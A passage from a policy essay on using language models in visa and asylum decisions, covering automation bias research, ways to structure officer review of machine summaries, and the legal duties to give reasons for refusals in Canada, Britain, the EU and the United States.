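If her lawyer is right that a model invented the duties, either the first or the fourth step would have stopped the letter. A careful reading at the fifth step could have caught any of the four errors. But the department says an officer had already verified the generated content, so the fifth step should not be the only safeguard.

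### Time, and the case for machine-written drafts

Recording findings takes time that visa officers may not have. A lawyer quoted by New Canadian Media cites internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary-residence application. At two minutes each, 100 applications take 200 minutes. If the officer refuses 40 of them and the procedure adds three minutes to each refusal, the total rises by 120 minutes, or 60%. The department's sample study estimated Chinook's efficiency gain at 18% to 30%, which the added time would more than cancel.

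An authority probably does not need a language model for short refusals like these. A template is enough if it has a blank that the officer must fill with a fact from the file. In *Shaikh*, a sentence about family ties that required the officer to list the applicant's relatives abroad would have exposed the mistake.

The calculation is different for permanent residence and asylum decisions, which can need pages of reasoning. Officers have to make notes on these files anyway, and a model can save them much of the writing. Preventing court challenges also saves time. If a challenge takes ten hours of staff time (an assumed figure), spending three extra minutes on each refusal breaks even if it prevents one challenge in every 200 refusals.

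The best argument for letting the model read the whole file and write the first draft is that officers' hurried notes are often poor. In *Khosravi*, a 2023 study-permit case, the applicant said she planned to build and run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer responded to her study plan with three boilerplate sentences, which the Federal Court found inadequate. A language model that had read her file would very likely have mentioned the hotel.

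Clear drafting also matters more now that applicants see the notes. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department has sent officers' decision notes with most temporary-residence refusals since July 2025. It extended this to most permanent-residence refusals in May 2026, three months after it refused Adé's application. The department tells applicants that the officer who made the final decision wrote the note, and that claim would be hard to defend if a model had supplied the reasons.

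However, a fuller draft would not have shown that the officer had considered Khosravi's plan. The boilerplate at least let the judge see that the reasons did not address the plan, while a fluent paragraph about the hotel could have hidden the officer's failure to consider it. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude from the case that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

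An authority can get much of the benefit of a model's wider reading without letting it draft first. After the officer records the findings, but before the decision, a separate tool could read the file and list the applicant's main points that no finding addresses. The officer should not see this list earlier, because they may then look only for the points on it. For Khosravi, the list would include the hotel, with a page reference, and the officer would have to write a finding about it. The tool should not suggest an outcome, and the officer should not assume that the list is complete.

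## Keeping officers from relying too much on the model

Canada's immigration department said an officer had verified the generated content in Kémy Adé's file, but her refusal letter described somebody else's job. Most of the controls described so far depend on an officer noticing errors, so an authority needs to know how often its officers catch them and what would help them catch more.

### Three ways a review can fail

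Suppose an asylum claimant says in her interview that police arrested her in March, released her after two weeks and arrested her again in June. An officer who works from a machine-made summary could fail her in any of these ways:

- **Accepting a wrong output.** The summary dates the first arrest to May, and the officer uses that date although the transcript has March.
- **Missing what the output leaves out.** The summary omits her release, so her statement that she was at home in April looks false.
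- **Following the output selectively.** The summary describes her dates as inconsistent. The officer accepts this because he already distrusts people from her country, but would have checked it for someone else. Researchers call this *selective adherence*.

Reviewers can detect selective adherence only by comparing how officers treat similar outputs about different groups, because each decision to trust the summary may look reasonable on its own.

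People can also reject good advice from an algorithm, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. A rule that simply encourages officers to distrust the tool could therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

A trial put some doctors in a position close to that of an officer with a faulty summary. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could see error-free suggestions, while the rest could see suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted.

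About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model. Patel, who writes a newsletter on medical AI, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases and that doctors exposed to them scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. He calls this a 14-point drop. The plain difference is 11.6 points, so his figure is probably statistically adjusted. If the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, scores in those cases fell by about 23 points on average.

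GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Every doctor had taken the course on AI, so the trial does not show whether it helped. But 20 hours of training and complete freedom to ignore the model were not enough to keep the doctors from relying too much on it.

Benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles relied too little on accurate suggestions. Nava, which developed a chatbot for them, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered questions that clients might ask. Without suggestions, they answered 49% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised their score by 27 percentage points, to about 76%. They could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, so they must have disregarded many correct ones.

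In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. But participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. That policy would not work for interview summaries, because a model's confidence in what it has written doesn't reliably show whether it has left something out.

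### Experiments that found little automation bias

The largest relevant experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed.

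About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both AIs equally often, so the warning made no apparent difference. They did not follow either closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

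Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also turned their choices against Italians. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But in their data, participants' stated preferences had about the same influence with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the AI neither increased nor reduced how much people acted on their prejudices.

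Other studies give clearer evidence of selective adherence. In *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), Dutch police officers received advice from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. They followed the advice when it matched their professional intuition, and explaining the advice did not affect their trust in it. In another experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They showed no automation bias, but were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

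These experiments' results differ partly because they compared different things. The doctors' trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, while the teacher experiment compared an algorithm with a human expert, so people who trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much would have shown no automation bias.

The information available to participants also differed. The Joint Research Centre showed its participants each applicant's education, income and interview score, and had asked them beforehand what they valued, so they had grounds for disagreeing with the AI. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which the qualified candidates had equal credentials and participants followed the AI's racial bias. People seem to depend more on advice when they have little else to base a decision on.

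An officer who reads only a summary has very little else to go on. The doctors' result is therefore a better guide to the risks of summary tools than the reassuring results from experiments in which all the evidence was on the screen. Even the doctors had more to go on than such an officer, because they could read the patient's case for themselves.

### What is known about visa and asylum officers

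None of these experiments tested immigration officers. The main direct evidence is the British asylum pilot, in which no officer interviewed about the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced a decision. According to the Home Office evaluation, they also saw no potential for influence, because the tool does not replace any stage of the process.

The Home Office interviewed only 11 officers about the summaries. If nine of the 45 officers who had the tool in the second phase had been influenced and would have admitted it, a random sample of 11 would still have had about a 6% chance of missing all nine. The sample was probably not random, since the evaluation warns of bias in who chose to respond.

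The main problem is that people often do not know what influenced them, and a larger sample would not solve it. An officer can sincerely report reaching an independent view even when a summary determined which parts of the transcript seemed important. Officers also have a reason to deny any influence, because admitting it could suggest that they had not done their job. The doctors' trial avoided these problems by comparing decisions made after good advice with decisions made after bad advice, rather than relying on what people said about themselves.

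The pilot provides even less evidence on selective adherence. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between officers with and without summaries, but the pilot had too few cases to test every group. The risk is real, since Mao and Zhao cite research in which immigration officers' emotions, stereotypes and cultural values affected their decisions.

Switzerland's asylum authority has run a randomised experiment on where refugees should live, though not on who receives protection. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers about 2,000 cases from January 2020 to June 2023. For half of them, a statistical model recommended the canton, or region, that would be best for employment overall. For the rest, software picked a canton at random within the same quotas. Placement officers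 made the final choice without knowing whether a recommendation came from the model or was random.

Recommending the location the model chose raised the chance that a refugee would be placed there by about 88 percentage points, so officers must have followed at least about 88% of those recommendations. Refugees for whom the tool recommended the model's choice worked 2.2 percentage points more of their first three years than the others, who worked 22.3% of the time, so following the tool was good for refugees on average. But the officers' high rate of agreement is not evidence that they could have recognised a bad recommendation.

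*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses a field experiment in an American criminal court, where a judge received risk scores for some arrested people when deciding on their release before trial. The judge could overrule the tool, and the judge's decisions were better overall than its recommendations, unless a bad outcome after release counts as much worse than unnecessary harshness. However, the judge was already harsher on men than on women, and the scores appear to have widened that gap. The experiment covered criminal detention rather than immigration detention or visas, and officials can disagree with a score much more easily than with a summary.

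### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, doubts that oversight by individual officials can bear the weight that the law puts on it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they could. His argument has three steps:

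1. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They accept bad outputs, override good ones and often do not notice their own deference.
2. A rule requiring human oversight therefore gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a tool that would be unacceptable by itself by pointing to the person who will check it.
3. When the tool causes harm, the blame falls on that person, who did not choose or design the tool, and not on the agency or the supplier.

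*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) says that American policymakers are quickly adopting human review as their default safeguard. British ministers similarly defend the asylum tools by saying that an officer makes every decision.

The best reply comes from child protection. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied American child-welfare staff whose risk-scoring tool had displayed some wrong scores. The staff overrode many of the errors, as Green acknowledges. Without the staff, every wrong score would have taken full effect. But they also had information about the families that did not come from the score, and an officer who has only a summary lacks such information.

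Green considers better review designs, such as prompting people to form their own view first, but doubts that they are enough. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for a similar requirement in European law.

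Green is right about rules that require only a human signature. His argument is weaker against a review whose success rate the authority has measured, and his proposal would allow such a review. The practical question is therefore how many of a tool's errors the authority's officers catch.

### What a thousand summaries would miss

The following invented figures illustrate how much it matters what officers read. A tool summarises 1,000 asylum interviews, and 150 of the summaries (15%) omit a fact that matters to the claim. Officers who read the transcript catch 80% of these omissions, while those who read only the summary catch 10%, perhaps by remembering the interview or noticing a gap in the story.

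If every officer reads the transcript, 30 omissions remain. The number rises to about 83 if officers read the transcript in half the cases, and to 135 if they read only the summary. In all three situations, the authority could truthfully say that an officer had reviewed every summary.

Halving the tool's omission rate to 7.5% would not make up for officers no longer reading transcripts. Officers who read only summaries would still miss about 68 omissions, compared with about 30 for officers who read transcripts and use the unimproved tool. To match that without anyone reading transcripts, the tool would have to omit a material fact in only about 3.3% of summaries.

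A better tool may also make officers less careful, since they will find fewer errors and see less reason to check. An authority should measure officers' performance again after an upgrade, even if the new model is clearly more accurate.

### Why a low override rate proves little

An override is a departure from the tool's output. For a summary, it means that the officer corrects the text or adds a missing fact. Managers may read a low override rate as a sign that the tool is accurate, while critics may read it as a sign that officers approve whatever they receive. Both could be wrong, as two invented offices illustrate:

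| Per 1,000 summaries | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a material omission | 20 | 150 |
| Share that officers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Corrections that managers see | 16 | 15 |
| Omissions that survive | 4 | 135 |

The override rate alone does not show whether officers rely too much on the model. A low rate, such as 1.5%, could come from an office with a good tool and careful officers, or from one with a poor tool and officers who rarely read the transcript. A high rate is also ambiguous, because officers may be correcting a bad tool or rejecting good outputs that do not fit their expectations.

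To interpret the rate, managers need to know what share of omissions officers catch. If the corrections are right, managers can estimate the number of defective summaries by dividing the number of corrections by that share. In office B, officers made 15 corrections and caught 10% of omissions, so the estimate is 150 defective summaries. Managers can measure the share most directly by planting known errors and counting how many of them officers find.

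### How to organise the review

The officer should form an independent view before seeing the summary. An officer who conducted the interview can write a short note straight afterwards, listing the main events, their order and anything that remained unclear. The software would release the summary only after saving this note. The officer can then check the transcript wherever the note and the summary differ. An officer who did not conduct the interview should read the transcript first, then use the summary as a check.

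The evidence for this measure is moderate. Green treats first-view prompts as a partial remedy. They can also make an officer too attached to an early mistake. In an experiment on identifying military aircraft, about 9,000 adults in nine countries gave an answer before seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers only 23% of the time, though the advice was sometimes wrong. The officer should therefore be free to revise the note, with both versions kept.

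A note that takes five minutes to write would use about a fifth of the 23 minutes that summaries saved in the British pilot. If the officer did not conduct the interview, reading the transcript first would probably cancel most of the saving. In a visa interview that lasts a few minutes, the officer may only have time to write one line on the main concern.

An authority could test whether the notes work by requiring them in a random half of cases. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a child-protection trial that assigned each household to a single group, so a family that returned stayed in the same group. An asylum authority should likewise put relatives whose claims depend on each other in the same group.

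Officers should have the source record open beside the summary during the review. The child-welfare staff could correct wrong scores partly because they had other information about the families. Explanations of the output are no substitute for the record, since they had no effect on the Dutch police officers, and in the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Giving officers the record takes little extra work where the files are already digital, but it does not help if they have no time to read it.

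De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on automated advice. Officers therefore need enough time to read the whole transcript, however long it is, and managers should not be able to cut that time by raising targets.

This is the most expensive measure. If reviewing a claim takes 49 minutes with the transcript and summary, roughly as in the British pilot, and five minutes with the summary alone, the difference over 1,000 claims is about 733 hours. In the earlier example, officers who read the transcripts catch 105 more omissions, which works out to about seven extra hours per omission, or £280 if an officer's hour costs £40. An asylum appeal reportedly costs about £4,000, so the reading covers its cost if it prevents one appeal for every 14 omissions it catches, not counting the harm to someone wrongly refused.

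To find out whether officers are reading carefully, the authority should plant errors in a small number of summaries. Specialists can copy the kinds of omission they have found in real summaries, because invented errors may be too easy to spot. If officers catch 80% of 50 planted omissions, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish careful reading from almost none. If each test case takes 49 minutes, officers will spend about 41 hours on all 50, and specialists will need additional time to prepare them.

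Planted errors can also reveal selective adherence. Specialists can put the same damaging mistake into files that differ only in the applicant's nationality. If officers catch it in 80% of the files for one nationality and 50% for another, they are not checking equally. Measuring this difference takes more test cases than measuring a general catch rate, because the authority has to compare groups.

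A planted error must never affect a real claim, so the safest test uses altered copies of closed cases, mixed into the ordinary queue. Officers should know that the programme exists but not which files belong to it. The software should show them the error as soon as they finish the file, giving them the immediate feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews said they lacked.

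Training can support these tests but should not replace them. Defense One (2026) reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought a study of military cadets suggested that training could reduce automation bias, though he cautioned that cadets' training is probably not typical. In the aircraft experiment, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make some officers more trusting. Practising on summaries with real omissions is likely to be more useful to officers than a general course on AI.

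When an officer overrides the tool, the authority should also record what the officer changed, which page supports the change, whether it helped or harmed the applicant, and whether a second reader agreed. Managers can then compare overrides by nationality and by officer. If only overrides require an explanation, agreeing with the tool becomes the quicker choice, so officers who accept a summary should also have to cite the passages they relied on. Assuming this takes two minutes per case, it adds about 33 hours per 1,000 cases.

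Officers must be able to disagree with the model without being penalised. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI. Junior British visa officers have faced a more direct penalty, because files they referred to senior colleagues did not count towards their daily targets.

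Officers should get full credit for a case that they correct, refer or delay for a good reason. Managers should not set targets for more or fewer overrides, because officers could meet them without reading anything. This freedom will take some time and lead to some mistaken overrides. Officers should still have to justify each override from the record, since De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they must answer to others for their decisions.

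## What reasons the law requires for a refusal

The applicant usually sees only the refusal letter, however carefully an officer reviews the model's output. Each legal system sets its own minimum for what that letter must contain.

Reasons help the applicant decide how to respond to a refusal. Someone who learns that the officer doubted her account of her job can correct any mistake, apply again with better evidence, or conclude that a challenge would be pointless. Reasons also let a court check the decision, because a judge cannot test a conclusion without knowing its basis. *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on two visa refusals, relies on both purposes. An officer who must give reasons also has to find facts that support the refusal.

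Long reasons for a refusal take time to write, and detailed ones can show dishonest applicants what to put in their next application. These arguments for brevity carry more weight for a tourist visa than for an asylum claim, and the law in most places accordingly requires fuller reasons for refusing asylum.

### Canada

The leading Canadian judgment is *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian spies who were living as Canadians under false names. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate because his parents had worked for a foreign government. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was unreasonable, because the exception to citizenship by birth that the Registrar applied covers only children whose parents had diplomatic privileges and immunities. The court also used the case to restate how judges should review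 officials' decisions in general.

Judges now presume that they should ask whether a decision was reasonable, rather than whether they would have made it themselves. A reasonable decision shows "justification, transparency and intelligibility", according to the passage reproduced in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*, and the relevant facts and law must support it. A decision can fail because its reasoning is incoherent, or because it cannot be justified given the evidence or the statute. As Daly notes in *One Year of Vavilov*, a judge may not write better reasons to rescue a defective decision. Justice Grammond applied this principle in *Safarian* when he refused to consider a reason that the government's lawyer first gave at the hearing.

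Under *Vavilov*, officers must address the central arguments but not every argument, and their reasons must reflect the stakes when a decision would affect someone severely. The reasons do not have to be long.

The Federal Court accepts visa refusals only a few sentences long and presumes that the officer considered all the evidence. *Mehrara* (2024), a study-permit case, shows the limits of this approach. The legal blog post *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from Administrative Law Matters, reprints the refusal. The officer wrote that the applicant's ties to Iran were weaker because close family would travel too, and that the remaining ties were not enough "to motivate departure from Canada". The officer also found it unclear why a self-employed 38-year-old with a business to maintain would choose to study.

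These reasons were fairly specific, since they mentioned the applicant's age, work and family. But the applicants had sent detailed evidence of how the course fitted the main applicant's education, work experience and business plans. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she preferred her own doubts to that evidence. A drafting tool therefore needs to do more than add personal details to a template, because the letter has to address what the applicant submitted.

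### Britain

British common law imposes no general duty on public authorities to give reasons, but fairness or legislation often requires them. The usual standard comes from a planning case, *South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004). Reasons can be brief, but they must be intelligible and adequate, and must let the reader understand the conclusions on the main disputed issues. A challenge to inadequate reasons succeeds only if they have substantially prejudiced the person who brings it.

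For visit visas, this standard resembles the Canadian one. An officer can ignore a minor document but not the main evidence on whether the applicant will go home.

The requirements are stricter for asylum refusals. The Immigration Rules require these refusals to state the reasons in fact and in law, and since *Bugdaycay* (1987) courts have given "the most anxious scrutiny" to decisions that may put someone's life at risk. In *YH (Iraq)* (2010), Lord Justice Carnwath explained that the decision's reasoning must therefore show that the officer has properly taken into account "every factor which might tell in favour of an applicant". He added that anxious scrutiny works both ways, because being too ready to believe contrived stories does not help genuine claimants.

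This standard gives claimants some protection against omissions, even if they never learn that the Home Office used a language model. If a refusal letter relies on a contradiction that exists only because the model's summary left out a date, the claimant's lawyer can compare the letter with the transcript and show that the letter ignores a fact in the claimant's favour. The lawyer does not need to see the summary or prove what the officer read.

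The protection is weaker when the letter mentions every favourable fact but the officer gave some of them too little weight because the summary understated their importance. The lawyer then has to challenge the officer's judgement, which is much harder.

### EU visa refusals

Article 32 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 810/2009 establishing a Community Code on Visas (Visa Code)* (2009) requires authorities to use a standard form to notify applicants that a short-stay visa has been refused and why. The officer ticks one or more preprinted grounds and can add details under "Remarks". One ground is reasonable doubt about the applicant's intention to leave before the visa expires, which is the closest European equivalent of weak ties.

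In the 2020 judgment, also called *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* after the two applicants, the Court of Justice considered how much a ticked box explains about a refusal. Both applicants wanted to visit family in the Netherlands. R.N.N.S., an Egyptian man, wanted to see his parents-in-law, and K.A., a Syrian woman living in Saudi Arabia, wanted to see her children. The Dutch foreign ministry refused both applicants visas because another EU country had objected. On each form, it ticked a box stating that one or more countries considered the applicant a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The form named neither the country nor the type of threat.

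R.N.N.S. learned only after going to court that the objection came from Hungary. He wrote to Hungarian diplomats in several countries but got no explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the refusing authority must use the "Remarks" space to name the objecting country and the specific ground, and where appropriate to give the essence of the reasons. It must also tell the applicant which authority to ask about remedies in that country. Dutch courts can check that the consultation followed the rules, for example that Hungary objected to the right person, but only Hungarian courts can decide whether the objection was justified.

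By then the EU had already adopted a new form that lists the four threats separately. The judgment still matters for other vague grounds, because it rests on the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People must be able to find out the reasons for a decision, either from the decision itself or on request. A court must also be able to examine the facts and law the authority relied on, not only the ticked box. However, authorities have broad discretion, so the court checks only that the decision has a sufficiently solid factual basis and contains no manifest error.

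It is less clear whether a box about the intention to leave is enough on its own. An authority could argue that this box, unlike the Dutch one, gives a single ground. The applicant could answer that she still doesn't know which facts caused the doubt. The judgment does not settle this, but the authority would be safest adding the main facts under "Remarks", and it should at least provide them on request.

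The judgment may also help an applicant whose refusal depends on a model's risk flag. The Dutch officers passed on an adverse result without explaining its basis, as an officer might do with such a flag. The analogy isn't exact, since the court considered another government's objection under a specific procedure. But it would be odd if an applicant had a right to know that Hungary considered her a security threat, yet no right to know why a model had flagged her as one.

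EU asylum law, like the British rules, separately requires a refusal to state its reasons in fact and in law.

### Explaining an automated result

The GDPR adds a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The *SCHUFA* judgment settled when a score counts as such a decision. It did not settle how much people may learn about the logic behind the decision, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes, but the court answered that question in 2025.

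In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, the firm sent her a score that contradicted it by suggesting very good credit, and told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

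The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The firm had to explain any difference between the score she received and the one used against her. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and let the person understand which of their personal data the system used. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

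Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that trade secrecy does not automatically rule out an explanation. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A visa authority therefore could not refuse to give an applicant an explanation simply because its supplier will not reveal how a scoring tool works.

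This right covers automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, so it would apply to a risk score that officers almost always follow, but not normally to a neutral interview summary. British courts may take the judgment into account but are not bound by it. Britain's own law requires authorities to give people information about significant decisions that are solely automated.

Article 86 of the AI Act will cover more cases. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an authority decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if an officer makes the final decision, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is due to start with the other high-risk duties in December 2027, and EU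 or national law can restrict it. It does not cover tools that qualify for the Act's exemption, which probably include neutral summarisers.

When a system at impact level II or above contributes to a refusal, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires the department to explain in plain language the system's role, its output, the criteria it used and the main factors behind the decision. The Directive is an instruction to departments, not a statute, but it covers tools that only assist an officer.

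### The United States

American law requires much less of consular officers than of immigration officers inside the country. When a consular officer finds someone inadmissible, the statute requires a written notice that states the finding and lists the legal provision, except for certain grounds related to crime and national security. The State Department still expects officers to send a notice in those cases unless it instructs or permits them not to.

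A refusal for weak ties is different because it falls under section 214(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which presumes that every visitor intends to immigrate until they show otherwise. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires the officer to inform the applicant of the ground of refusal and to note the reason on the application. The U.S. State Department's manual for consular officers, *NIV Refusals* (2025), also prescribes the refusal letter. The letter tells every such applicant that they have not shown "ties that will compel you to return to your home country" and does not mention their job, family or documents.

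The manual sets a higher standard for the decision than for the refusal letter. An officer may not refuse someone for fitting a profile such as "young" or "single", and must base the refusal on the applicant's specific circumstances. If a refusal seems counterintuitive, the officer should record the factors behind it in the case notes. The officer must also explain the refusal politely and clearly, although the explanation "need not be lengthy". Supervisors review refusals, but the applicant cannot tell from the standard letter whether the officer followed these rules.

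A language model has nothing to draft in a weak-ties letter because the wording is fixed, but officers may write their own letters for inadmissibility and for applications that need more documents or checks. The manual also says that officers have a statutory responsibility to decide eligibility themselves and may not delegate it to clerical staff or, with one exception, to another officer. That passage does not mention software, but adopting a model's conclusion would be hard to reconcile with the principle.

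Courts add little to these duties. Under consular nonreviewability, judges generally do not examine visa refusals. The Supreme Court has assumed a narrow exception when a refusal burdens an American citizen's own constitutional rights. The test comes from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist speak. If the government gives a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason", meaning one that appears lawful and honest, the court inquires no further. In a 2015 case, two justices accepted a citation to the statute as sufficient.

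The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) left even less room for a challenge. Sandra Muñoz, an American lawyer, had married Luis Asencio-Cordero, who is from El Salvador. In 2015 a consular officer refused him an immigrant visa, citing only a provision about people who intend to engage in unlawful activity. The couple guessed that the officer had taken his tattoos for signs of gang membership, and submitted a gang expert's opinion that they were not. The State Department confirmed the finding without explaining it. The couple sued, and after almost two years of litigation the department disclosed that the officer had concluded from an interview, a criminal review and the tattoos that Asencio-Cordero belonged to the gang MS-13.

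The court held that a citizen has no fundamental right to have a foreign spouse admitted, so the Constitution did not require the government to give Muñoz a reason. It also held that *Mandel* does not give citizens a general right to an explanation of someone else's refusal. If a model had misread her husband's tattoos or left his answers out of a summary, the notice would have looked the same.

Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, contrasted this with applications for permanent residence made inside the United States. For those applications, the immigration agency must explain which requirements the applicant has not met and why, or set out the positive and negative factors and the weight it gave them. She also doubted that internal checks make up for the difference. Inspectors found that managers at the embassy in Santo Domingo had missed 23% of the refusals they should have reviewed in one quarter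 of 2018. In Bogotá, managers had required officers to average 30 interviews an hour, or one every two minutes.

### The four systems compared

| System | How specific must the reasons be? | Must they address the evidence? | Must the authority explain a tool's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Specific enough to follow the officer's reasoning | Yes, the central evidence | Not under *Vavilov*; yes under the Directive, from level II |
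| Britain, visas | Brief conclusions on the main disputed issues | Yes, on those issues | Information about the decision, only if it is solely automated |
| Britain, asylum | Reasons in fact and law | Yes, including every factor in the claimant's favour | As for British visas |
| EU, short-stay visas | A ground on the standard form, with details where the ground is too vague | Not point by point, but the facts must be available for review | Yes for automated decisions; from December 2027 also for high-risk tools |
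| US, consulates | A legal ground, with a fixed letter for weak ties | No | No |
| US, residence applications inside the country | The requirement not met and why, or the factors weighed | Yes, where the agency weighs factors | No general duty |

### One refusal at three levels of detail

Suppose a 29-year-old pharmacist from Tunis applies to visit her sister for three weeks. She sends a letter from her employer approving the leave, proof that she cares for her mother, and stamps from two earlier trips from which she returned on time. The officer refuses her for insufficient ties to her home country. The reasons might take any of these forms:

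1. "You have not shown sufficient ties to your home country."
2. "You have not shown sufficient ties to your home country. You have worked for your employer for only four months, you rent your home, and your sister lives in the country you wish to visit."
3. The second version, followed by: "Your employer has approved your leave, but your contract ends a week before your planned return. You care for your mother, but your brother lives with her and shares that work. You returned on time from two earlier trips, but you had a permanent job then. On balance, I am not satisfied that you would leave."

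| System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, consulates | Enough, with the legal provision | More than required | More than required |
| EU, short-stay visas | Arguable, if the facts are available on request | Probably enough | Enough |
| Britain, visas | Not enough | Probably not enough | Enough |
| Canada | Not enough | Not enough | Enough |

The second version would fail in Canada for the same reason as the refusal in *Mehrara*. It gives facts about the applicant but does not address the evidence that she would return. If she had sent only a form and a passport, the same two sentences might well be adequate, because there would be no contrary evidence to address. A fixed word count or number of facts is therefore a poor test of whether a letter is adequate.

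Ties to the home country are not the test in an asylum case, so none of the versions could serve as an asylum refusal. An asylum letter would have to engage with the evidence at least as closely as the third version does and cover every favourable factor.

None of the versions says whether a tool was involved. If a risk tool had rated the application high-risk, and officers almost always refused such applications, a European authority would also need to provide an explanation like this under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: "A risk tool rated your application high-risk, mainly because of your short employment and your sister's address. The rating would have been medium-risk if you had held your job for a year."

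This addition alone would not be adequate in Canada. It explains how the tool reached its rating, but not why someone who started a job four months ago and returned on time from two earlier trips would not go home.

### Justifying a decision and explaining its cause

Most of the rules above require a *justification*, meaning facts and law that support the decision. The rules on automated decisions also require a *causal account*, meaning a description of what actually produced the decision, so a refusal letter can meet one requirement but not the other.

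For example, a machine-made summary might attribute another person's visa overstay to the pharmacist's sister. The officer decides to refuse because of the overstay, then writes the third version, which does not mention it. Every sentence in the letter is true and a court could find the refusal reasonable, but the applicant never gets a chance to correct the mistake that led to it.

There are good arguments for asking officers only for a justification. An officer's account of what influenced her may be sincere but wrong. A court can check a justification against the file, but it has no similar way to check what an officer was thinking. Officials may also deliberate less frankly if they expect to disclose every passing doubt. In *Mehrara*, Justice Battista held that an officer's working notes are evidence of her thoughts, which are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether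 her reasons are adequate.

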